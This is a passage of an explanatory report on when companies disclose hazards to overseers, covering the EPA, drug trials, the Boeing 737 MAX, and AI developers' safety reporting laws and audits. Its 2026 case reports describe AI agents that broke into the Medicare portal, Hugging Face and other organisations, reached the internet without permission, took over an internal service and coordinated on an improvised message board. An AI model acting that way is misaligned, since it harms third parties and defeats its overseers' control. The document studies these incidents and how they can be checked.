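The cap mattered to large companies because after 167 animal studies, or 67 studies involving humans, each additional one was free. A company with 500 late animal studies would pay an average of $2,000 for each. The EPA also announced that it would actively pursue companies that didn't take part, which made staying silent riskier. Companies originally had until October 1991 to finish, but EPA (1991) extended the deadline to 28 February 1992 and allowed petitions for more time.

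The usual estimate is that companies handed over more than 10,000 studies under the amnesty. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* puts the total number of substantial-risk submissions since 1977 at over 20,000. Studies and submissions may not correspond exactly, but the amnesty seems to account for about half of that total.

The number of submissions shows that a great deal had gone unreported, but not that companies deliberately hid 10,000 hazards. Some had misread the rule, and others may not have known what was in their files. The deal also encouraged them to submit doubtful cases. A company that had reached the cap paid nothing to add a borderline study, but risked the full penalty if it left out one that the EPA considered reportable. Some of the submissions were therefore probably precautionary.

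The amnesty worked partly because it was a one-time offer. A company that expected another amnesty in a few years would have less reason to report its next bad result immediately. The EPA reduced this danger by treating every study submitted under the amnesty as a prior violation, which could raise the penalty for future violations.

#### Reports that nobody reads

Collecting reports doesn't guarantee that anyone will use them. According to The Intercept (2021), the EPA posted 481 substantial-risk reports to a public database in 2017 and 569 in 2018, but only one between the start of 2019 and November 2021. Companies had kept submitting reports, and the public was missing information on more than 1,200 chemicals. The EPA has since described a backlog that grew over four years, and says a special team reviewed more than 3,000 submissions to clear it. Non-confidential reports now go onto the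 public database automatically.

### What drug companies told the regulator and what they published

Drug trials allow an unusually direct comparison because the FDA and readers of medical journals received reports about the same research. Companies had to register with the FDA any trial they planned to use in an application for approval, and then submit its results. They did not have to publish the trial in a journal.

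Erick Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, traced 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with more than 12,000 patients, from the FDA's files to the journals:

| The FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
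| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have seen 51 trials, of which 48, or 94%, appeared positive. The FDA considered 51% of the full set positive. On average, the drugs looked about a third more effective in the published articles than in the FDA's data. Selective publication exaggerated the drugs' benefits, but they still worked better than a placebo in the FDA's data.

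The FDA had the negative results all along. It knew which trials existed, so it would have noticed if a company had failed to submit one. Doctors couldn't tell when a trial was missing, so they couldn't treat its absence as bad news. This closely resembles Dye's model, in which a firm can keep quiet because outsiders don't know whether it has any information. However, Turner and colleagues couldn't tell how often companies had held papers back and how often journals had rejected them.

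Publication has improved since then. In a 2022 update, Turner and colleagues examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Of the 15 that the FDA did not consider positive, journals had published seven accurately, compared with three of 36 in the earlier group. Companies now have to register most trials publicly, which makes missing results easier to notice, though the comparison can't show how much registration contributed to the improvement.

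Since 2007, US law has also required sponsors to post the results of many trials on a public website, generally within a year of completion. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre, 2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. Only 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. The FDA could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day for late results, but at the time of the study it had never done so. Commercial sponsors complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, so the failures can't all be attempts to protect profits. Many research groups probably gave the task a low priority because nobody punished them for reporting late.

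### Does silence unravel in real markets?

If consumers and investors treated silence as the worst possible news, a new duty to disclose would not change what they buy, because they would already have inferred the undisclosed information. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, Alan Mathios (2000) tested this with supermarket data on salad dressing. Before the United States made nutrition labels compulsory in the 1990s, nearly all low-fat dressings carried one voluntarily. Most other dressings had no label, and their fat content varied widely. When labels became compulsory, the highest-fat dressings lost sales, so shoppers had not fully understood what a missing label implied.

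Film studios sometimes refuse to show a film to critics before its release, and these films tend to be worse than average. Cinema audiences don't fully take this into account. *To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) reports that withholding a film from critics raised its US box office revenue by 20% to 30%, compared with similar films that critics had seen. This is consistent with the laboratory results of Jin and colleagues, in which receivers were too generous towards senders who stayed silent.

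Investors have more money at stake and more reason to be suspicious. In *Learning to Disclose*, Thomas Bourveau, Matthias Breuer and Robert Stoumbos (2020) studied American streetcar companies of the 1890s. No regulator required these companies to publish their accounts, but a trade publication began to print financial information from those willing to provide it. Disclosure spread gradually over several years, whereas the simplest theory predicts that it would happen all at once. They attribute the delay to the time companies and investors needed to learn how others would behave. The streetcar market helped them learn, because investors could compare many similar companies and regularly saw how their investments performed.

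The audits in Gujarat were less encouraging. Around 30% of the plants in the trial submitted no audit report in a given year, even though the regulator could close a plant for this. Some claimed the rule didn't apply to them. Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants under the old system were less likely to submit. A regulator that assumed the worst about every missing report would have caught these plants, but also punished plants that really were exempt.

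### How the models compare with the field

The auditing models correctly predict the direction of behaviour. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cleaned up when honest reports exposed them to serious penalties, and chemical companies searched their files when the EPA made reporting cheap and threatened those that stayed silent. The models are less accurate about how many people respond. Sponsors of drug trials faced almost no risk of a fine, yet they reported 41% of trials on time. In its first year, the Gujarat reform added no penalty for inaccurate auditors beyond the existing threat to their certificates, but auditors already reported much higher pollution than under the old system. They may have worried about losing future work, or some may have preferred to do the job properly once they were paid enough to cover it.

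Unravelling is also less complete than the theory predicts, for more than one reason. Shoppers misjudged products even when they could see that a label was missing, and better warnings might help with that. Doctors couldn't see that trials were missing, a problem that only a list of the trials that exist can help with.

The regulator in Gujarat hardly looked at the audits it received, and the EPA let thousands of hazard reports pile up, whereas in most of the models an overseer that learns of a hazard acts on it. Companies that expect such inaction have less reason to fear reporting honestly, because a truthful report may lead to no penalty at all. But honest reports are also much less useful when the overseer doesn't act on them, and false reports are unlikely to be caught.

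Few of these cases show what a developer would do if honesty meant losing an approval worth billions. A chemical company that submitted an old study paid a modest fine and could usually go on selling the product. The antidepressant trials come closest, since companies gave the FDA negative results while asking it to approve the drug. But the FDA already knew about the trials, could demand the data, and would still approve a drug that had failed in some of them. A developer that runs its safety tests in private, and expects a single bad result to end its chances of approval, has much more reason to withhold it.

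## Case reports: who knew, and when the overseer was told

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators then read internal emails and test results that showed what Boeing knew while it was seeking a valuable safety approval, which they have rarely been able to reconstruct for any company. The AI incidents of 2026 are less well documented, and most of the dates come from the companies themselves.

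### What Boeing knew about MCAS

MCAS is flight-control software that pushes a plane's nose down when a sensor indicates that the nose is too high. In both crashes, a single faulty sensor triggered it repeatedly. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces what Boeing knew about the software and what it told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator.

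Boeing was more worried that the FAA would require simulator training than that it would refuse the plane. The company had told airlines that pilots of the older 737 could fly the MAX without such training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required it. A new system that could move the controls by itself put this selling point at risk.

The timeline below combines the committee's findings with the Transportation Department inspector general's *Timeline of Activities Leading to the Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 Aircraft* (2020) and the US Department of Justice's *Boeing Charged with 737 Max Fraud Conspiracy* (2021).

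| Date | What people at Boeing knew | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took over ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic" | Nothing |
| 2013 | Calling MCAS a new function could lead to more certification work and training | Boeing chose to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing function |
| Early 2016 | Engineers had extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far | Flight-test staff knew of the change, but the group that sets pilot training did not |
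| November 2016 | Two technical pilots, who dealt with the training group, learned of the change | Nothing, and in January 2017 one of them asked the group to delete MCAS from its report |
| August 2017 | A warning that two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX planes | Nothing until after the first crash |

In the approval game, the overseer is a single player that either has a piece of information or doesn't, but the FAA was many people. Other Boeing employees had told the FAA's airworthiness staff that MCAS now operated more widely, while the FAA group deciding on pilot training still believed the old description. The inspector general found that key certification engineers didn't know about the change either. So Boeing could truthfully say it had told the FAA, although the people who needed the information never got it.

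#### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The FAA doesn't have the staff to check every part of a new plane, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing. Several of these authorised employees knew about the ten-second test result, but none reported it to the FAA. In an internal survey that year, 39% of the authorised employees who answered said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

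The auditors in Gujarat depended on getting their next contract from the plants they inspected. Boeing's representatives were tied more strongly to the company, because they depended on it for their salaries and careers. The FAA's own specialists were only a partial safeguard. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) quotes a finding that FAA managers sometimes overruled them "at the behest of Boeing".

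#### How the facts came out

The training group learned about the change to MCAS only after the first crash, not through an audit or suspicion about Boeing's silence. That December, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but the FAA let it keep flying until after the second crash.

Uncovering the rest took legal powers and a great deal of work. According to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*, the committee spent 18 months investigating, reviewed about 600,000 pages of records and interviewed at least two dozen Boeing and FAA employees. Whistleblowers also testified. In February 2019, Boeing gave prosecutors messages from 2016 in which its chief technical pilot wrote that he had unknowingly lied to regulators, but the FAA didn't receive them until October, seven months after the second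 crash.

In January 2021, Boeing admitted concealing the change from the training group and agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to avoid prosecution. According to the law firm Constantine Cannon (2021), this included $1.77 billion for the airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. The penalty equalled Boeing's estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a fine equal to the gain deters concealment only if discovery is certain. The compensation raised the total to about ten times the saving, but Boeing paid it because planes had crashed. It might have paid nothing for a concealed flaw that never caused an accident.

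#### Was it a decision by the company?

Boeing had far more to lose from a crash than from simulator training, so a deliberate choice by a fully informed company is a poor explanation for this case. The House committee blamed a "culture of concealment". The Justice Department's agreement describes a narrower problem: two pilots deceived others, the deception was not widespread, and senior managers did not assist it. In 2022 a jury acquitted one of the two, the former chief technical pilot, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the change.

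These accounts call for different remedies from an overseer. If managers ordered the concealment, a larger fine on the company might have stopped it. If the engineers, the test pilots and the people who dealt with the FAA each knew only some of the facts, a fine would help only if it made Boeing combine what they knew. The evidence partly supports both accounts. The 2013 decision about how to describe MCAS was deliberate, but there is little sign that anyone then understood the full hazard.

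In May 2024, the Justice Department said Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up a proper fraud-prevention programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. A new settlement worth $1.1 billion followed in 2025, and the judge dismissed the case that November. Seven years after the first crash, no US court had convicted Boeing or any of its employees over the MAX.

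### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) was researching medical spending when it broke into an Australian government website. The site publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament. The agent retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records.

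The public learned of the breach 98 days later:

| Period | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to 12 August | 55 | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 24 September | 14 | OpenAI and a growing part of the Australian government |

OpenAI's security team found the breach while reviewing billions of old test and training runs. The team had recorded it by 12 August and may have found it a little earlier.

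On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there looked at the email for almost 36 hours, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post relaying Guardian reporting, adds that the agency first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email was sent, and said Altman did not mention the breach. It isn't clear whether Altman knew about it at the time.

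Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the delay at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned to inform people even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email.

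That last admission makes the case unusual, because the overseer would probably never have found out otherwise and staying silent carried little legal risk. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a Czech report, says companies could still decide whether to disclose such incidents. The government has since promised compulsory reporting within a fixed time. According to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, companies that report promptly should get some protection from penalties.

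### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The victim, Hugging Face, was the first to disclose this breach. The company, which hosts AI models and datasets, said on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI already held pieces of the answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report give these dates:

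- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and instances of agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a security test in progress and advised that the test didn't have to stop.
- On 5 July, security staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They removed the agents' access, and similar tests resumed on 7 July.
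- From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face.
- On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected its own data.
- On 19 July, another alert led to an investigation, which at first had no visible connection with Hugging Face.
- On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, and contacted the company again.
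- On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

Neither company could identify the culprit alone, but they did so by comparing records. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Atakan and colleagues' theory of cross-checking instead involves two informed parties who might lie to an overseer.

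It is hard to say when OpenAI "knew", because some of its staff had seen evidence of the hazard in late May, about eight weeks before the company understood the harm. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July response weren't aware of the message board or how much it mattered, and that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. At Boeing, too, no single person seems to have had all the relevant information. A duty to report known hazards would probably have produced no report in June, because nobody had yet connected the signs. A duty to report specific events, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission, would have applied whether or not anyone understood what those events meant.

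OpenAI's question on 17 July suggests that it did not yet suspect its own agents. It could have suspected them and asked in order to learn how much the victim knew, but this is less likely because the 20 July match came from OpenAI's own approach to Hugging Face.

The dates before 16 July rest almost entirely on OpenAI's word, though several are embarrassing to the company, which makes them easier to believe. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) offers little outside confirmation because it is about how the agents behaved, not when each person at OpenAI learned about it. It describes what two employees of METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research found during a total of six days at OpenAI. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

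### Three more companies come forward

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) traces the incidents back to April. Meta acknowledged an incident on 5 August. Google followed in September, after a press report.

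Nothing public before July suggested that so many developers had the same problem. The disclosures could have come so close together for at least three reasons, and each predicts something slightly different.

#### Unravelling

Before July, outsiders had little reason to think any particular AI company had evidence of such a break-in. After OpenAI's announcement, they could assume every large developer was searching its records. In Dye's model, silence becomes more suspicious as more firms are thought to have evidence.

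Suppose half of the companies that search find a break-in, and those that find nothing say so. If outsiders think only 20% of companies have searched, they should see an 11% chance that a silent company is hiding a break-in. If they think 90% have searched, the chance rises to 82%. OpenAI's announcement could therefore have put pressure on other companies even though it didn't mention them.

If this explanation is right, companies with clean records should also hurry to announce them. The closest example is Anthropic's statement at the parliamentary inquiry's October hearing that it had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none. But the statement covered only one country, came more than two months later, and outsiders can't check it. Unravelling depends on evidence that good firms can show, and a company can't easily prove that its logs contain no break-ins.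 Google's silence through August also suggests the pressure was not overwhelming.

#### Fear of exposure

A company may disclose because it expects somebody else to do it soon. Google's acknowledgement after a press report is the clearest example. OpenAI's two cases also fit. It went public one day after it linked its agents to Hugging Face, which was already investigating and had called in law enforcement, but waited at least 29 days to tell Services Australia, which did not already know.

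Other differences could explain that gap. The attack on Hugging Face was recent and much larger, and OpenAI had to warn the victim quickly to contain it. The Medicare breach was two months old when OpenAI found it, and was one of many incidents in the review.

OpenAI may have told Services Australia because it feared exposure by others, since fear of exposure by the victim can't explain why it disclosed the incident at all. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena about the Hugging Face incident, and other states had asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI has also notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. If each had a 3% chance of going public, the chance that at least one would do so is 95%. Once OpenAI had decided to notify most of them, it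 would have risked a great deal and gained little by leaving out the Australian government.

#### Time to find out

The simplest explanation is that companies disclosed once they knew. Searching old records is slow. Information Age reported that in the week before the hearing, OpenAI said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. This explanation accounts for 55 of the 84 days between the Medicare breach and the email to Services Australia, and may account for much of the delay at Anthropic.

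It doesn't account for the other 29 days. Kwon said OpenAI wanted more facts, but the company had disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July without complete facts. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that OpenAI later updated its first account to report limited use of four accounts on outside services. He argues that such corrections do no harm as long as the company dates them. OpenAI could have sent Services Australia a preliminary warning in August and corrected it later.

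On the present evidence, most of the delay before discovery was the time needed to detect the problem. Fear of exposure is a plausible explanation for why delays after discovery differed so much, but the evidence for it comes from two incidents at one company. The case for unravelling is weaker, because the companies that disclosed were admitting break-ins, and nobody has shown that they did so because of how outsiders would read their silence.

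#### Evidence that could settle it

The most useful evidence would be dated internal records from each company, which could show when it began to search, when somebody first recognised each incident, when it drafted a notice, and when a victim or journalist first got in touch. If companies drafted their notices before any outside contact, fear of a particular exposure would look less likely as their motive.

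OpenAI's notifications to more than 100 organisations would allow a better test than a comparison between companies. Some of the victims had presumably noticed something, while others had not. If OpenAI took about as long to notify both groups after finding the incidents, the time it needed would better explain the delay. If it notified the first group much sooner, even for incidents of similar severity, fear of exposure would be the better explanation. To test for unravelling, an investigator could ask whether companies whose searches found nothing published that result, and whether managers had discussed how outsiders would interpret silence.

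METR has called for independent investigations of such incidents, with deep access for outside researchers. According to The Decoder, they would cover which models and safeguards were involved, whether the agents tried to deceive people, and whether particular training caused the behaviour. An investigator with that access could also read the company's messages about when to disclose.

### Why the known cases are a biased sample

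Case reports cover only concealment that failed. The public learned about MCAS because planes crashed, and about the break-in at Hugging Face because the victim noticed it. Such cases can show how a company hid something and how the facts emerged, but not how often concealment succeeds.

They also make concealed hazards look more severe than they usually are. Suppose companies hide 100 hazards, of which ten are severe. If outsiders learn of 80% of the severe ones and 5% of the minor ones, they will know of eight severe cases and four or five minor ones. Nearly two thirds of the known cases will be severe, compared with a tenth of all the hidden hazards. An overseer that designed its checks around the known cases would prepare mainly for disasters and overlook most of what companies hide.

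Cases that companies report themselves have a different bias, because a company that searches harder finds more incidents. If another developer had as many incidents as OpenAI but searched only 5% of its records, it would find about five where OpenAI found 100, and would appear twenty times safer. Ranking developers by how many incidents they report would therefore penalize those that search more, which is the problem Polinsky and Shavell found with compulsory disclosure.

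Researchers can sometimes estimate the number of undetected cases by studying firms that suddenly came under much closer scrutiny. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied former clients of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the bankrupt energy company Enron. After Andersen collapsed, these firms had to find new auditors, and investors and the press examined them closely. By comparing the frauds revealed at these firms with those at other firms, they estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. The true share is probably lower, because even close scrutiny misses some frauds. A hazard that a developer never recorded also leaves much less to examine than financial fraud, which leaves accounts that a new auditor can check.

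The Hugging Face incident may have had a similar effect on AI developers, which would make the disclosures of July to September more informative than typical case reports. An overseer could also estimate the total number of incidents by comparing two lists, one from a developer's own search and the other from victims who noticed incidents independently. Suppose the developer lists 100 incidents and victims report ten, eight of which are on the developer's list. The search would then seem to catch about 80% of incidents, so the true total would be about 125. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. The estimate would be too low if the incidents that victims notice are also the easiest for the developer to find, and worthless if the developer saw the victims' reports before writing its list.

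## How AI developers' safety reports can be checked

The companies behind the 2026 break-ins largely chose what to disclose, and outsiders can check few of the dates they gave. Some safety reports are now required by law. California has required them since January 2026, New York and Illinois will from January 2027, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules since August 2026.

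### What developers must report

The three states use nearly the same template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Their strictest duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations and take in over $500 million a year. Under California's law, SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, such a company must:

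- publish a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators
- send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally
- report critical safety incidents

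A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about such risks, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to report serious incidents without undue delay. Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) quotes the code's requirement that qualified independent evaluators carry out model evaluations.

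The table compares the four regimes. The New York column follows the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois column follows summaries by two law firms, Cooley (*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026) and Latham & Watkins (*Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
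|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | The Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline for an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | No undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate rule |
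| Compulsory independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 | No, but the code requires outside evaluators |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

When a reporting deadline starts matters as well as how long it is. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that spends three weeks confirming a suspicion might argue that the 15 days start only after it has finished. New York's 72 hours begin as soon as the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, even if it is still investigating.

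Most of the 2026 break-ins would probably not have triggered either deadline. In both states, an incident counts if it falls into one of these categories:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk results in harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
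- A model deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The deception category requires no injury, but it excludes tests designed to provoke deception, and the developer has to judge how much the risk has risen. The list doesn't include an agent reaching the internet without permission, which OpenAI staff saw in May 2026. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

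### Fines compared with the gain from silence

Lawmakers also cut California's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly's analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its planned fines to a tenth of their original size. A first violation can now cost $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

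California and New York don't make developers wait for a safety approval. If they did, and the approval were worth $1 billion, a $3 million fine would meet the earlier condition for deterring concealment only if the overseer audited at least 99.7% of systems. Without an approval at stake, an honest report costs a developer whatever follows from it, such as a delayed release or lost customers, and the expected fine has to be at least as large as that cost. A $1 million fine therefore can't deter concealment when honesty costs more than $1 million, even if the overseer is certain to discover it. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $1 million in about 18 hours, and one with $50 billion does so in about ten minutes.

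A developer that hid a hazard might break three rules by failing to report it, publishing a misleading statement and ignoring its own framework, but the fines would still total only a few million dollars. Smaller companies that train such models must also report incidents, but neither the California nor the New York law sets a fine for those that don't.

The EU's maximum fine is much larger. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, it would be $1.5 billion, so a 20% chance of discovery would deter concealment whenever honesty costs less than $300 million. This assumes the Commission would impose the maximum, and the FDA's failure to fine anyone for late trial results shows that a regulator may never use such a power. The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, and require the provider to restrict or withdraw the model.

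A developer that conceals safety information can face fines, lawsuits and lost trust, but only if someone finds out. The state laws will therefore deter little concealment unless someone can check the reports.

### Integrity and truth

A safety report has *integrity* if nobody has altered it and it is about the model that people actually use. It is *true* if its claims are correct and it leaves out nothing material.

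A report can pass one of these checks and fail the other. Suppose a developer accurately reports that its model gave harmful answers in 1% of tests, then sells access to a different version. The report is true of the tested model, but customers can't rely on it for the version they use. If the developer instead sells the tested version but leaves out of the report a second test in which 20% of answers were harmful, the report covers the right model but is misleading.

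Standard formats don't solve this problem. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes machine-readable risk statements for AI systems, modelled on the component lists that software suppliers provide. These would make reports easier to compare, but a developer could still omit or misstate the most important information while filling in every other field correctly.

The available checks differ in which of the two properties they can confirm:

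| Check | What it can confirm | Whom the overseer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the developer's tests | The published results recur | The developer, to provide the right model |
| Secure hardware or cryptographic proof | A particular model produced a particular answer | The chip maker (for hardware), and whoever identified the tested model |
| Third-party audit | The company's claims match the evidence the auditor saw | The auditor, and the developer for whatever it supplied |
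| Embedded assessors | Safeguards work in practice as described | The assessors, and the developer to grant full access |
| Protected employee reports | Something is false or missing | The employee's knowledge and motives |

### Repeating tests on the right model

Outsiders can repeat many published tests through a developer's API, the connection that lets customers' software use a model. If the results match, the developer probably didn't invent them. But outsiders need to know that they are testing the model described in the report.

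In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined whether outsiders could verify that the model a company offers is the one it evaluated for safety. They looked at nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published numerical safety results, but none published enough for an outsider to make this check. All nine labelled their versions in some way, but only two published a central list showing which version each general product name currently referred to. A product name can stay the same when the model changes. DeepSeek, for example, has replaced the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" several times since May 2024.

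Six of the nine also had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or competitive uses in ways that could discourage independent testing. Abraham and Bucknall used only public documents and ordinary API access, so they couldn't see any reliable records that a company may keep but not publish. A regulator with the power to demand those records could do better than the researchers.

#### Changes after release

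A *silent update* is a change that materially affects a system's behaviour but that the provider does not disclose. A provider can make one by changing the model's weights, rewriting the system's standing instructions, loosening a safety filter or sending some requests to a cheaper model.

California requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but leaves developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide what counts as substantial. Abraham and Bucknall suggest three triggers for disclosure or re-evaluation: a change in capabilities, a shift in behaviour, and a replaced component.

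Developers should compare each updated system with the last version that somebody evaluated, rather than with the version just before it. Suppose a developer re-evaluates its system only when a single update raises the rate of harmful answers by at least 0.5 percentage points. Ten updates that each add 0.2 points would raise the rate from 1% to 3% without a new evaluation.

#### Proof of which model is running

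Secure hardware can help detect unannounced changes to an AI system. The evaluator records a fingerprint of the system it tested, a short code that would change if anyone altered the files. When the developer later runs the system, a protected part of the chip computes a fingerprint of the loaded files and signs it with a secret key. An outsider can then compare the two fingerprints. The outsider has to trust the chip maker, and attackers have sometimes bypassed such protections.

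A cryptographic proof can let an overseer check which model produced an answer without having to trust the chip it ran on. The developer commits to a set of weights, then proves that the answer came from a model with those weights, without revealing them. Producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer, which is a serious obstacle for the largest models.

Either method has to cover the whole system. If the fingerprint covers only the weights, a developer can switch off a safety filter and still pass the check. Neither method shows that the safety report is true, because a hazardous model also has a fingerprint.

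### Audits at different levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance for third-party audits. The first matches current best practice and relies heavily on information the company provides. At the second, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors can rule out materially significant deception only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

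For now, an audit can make deception harder but can't rule it out. An auditor who reads the test results a developer supplies may not know about results the developer left out.

Illinois is the first US state to require such audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* sets out the conditions. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report and give the state the full report on request.

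The developer still hires the auditor, much as plants in Gujarat did before the reform. The ban on financial interests presumably doesn't cover the audit fee, so an auditor may go easy on a developer to get next year's contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the company. It also suggests that a non-profit body audit the auditors, using government-approved standards.

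The Illinois audit also checks whether a developer complies with the law and its own framework, rather than whether its model is safe. A developer could therefore pass with a framework that promises little.

Audit findings can also go out of date within days or weeks. A company that updated its model every month would release about 11 new versions between annual audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that findings lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, and that auditors combine periodic reviews with continuous monitoring.

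### Assessors inside the company

An *embedded assessor* is an independent evaluator with access similar to an employee's, usually working in the developer's offices. Nuclear plants, banks and slaughterhouses have long had inspectors on site. Charnock and colleagues describe the first two such assessments of AI developers' internal systems, both conducted in 2026.

In March, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This helps an overseer because even an honest developer can't report a weakness it hasn't found.

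METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI showed the limits of such access. The investigators couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded assessors, in Anthropic's case on an ongoing basis. As with any promise to disclose, a developer may want to back out once there is something to find, and a voluntary arrangement gives the overseer no right to prevent this.

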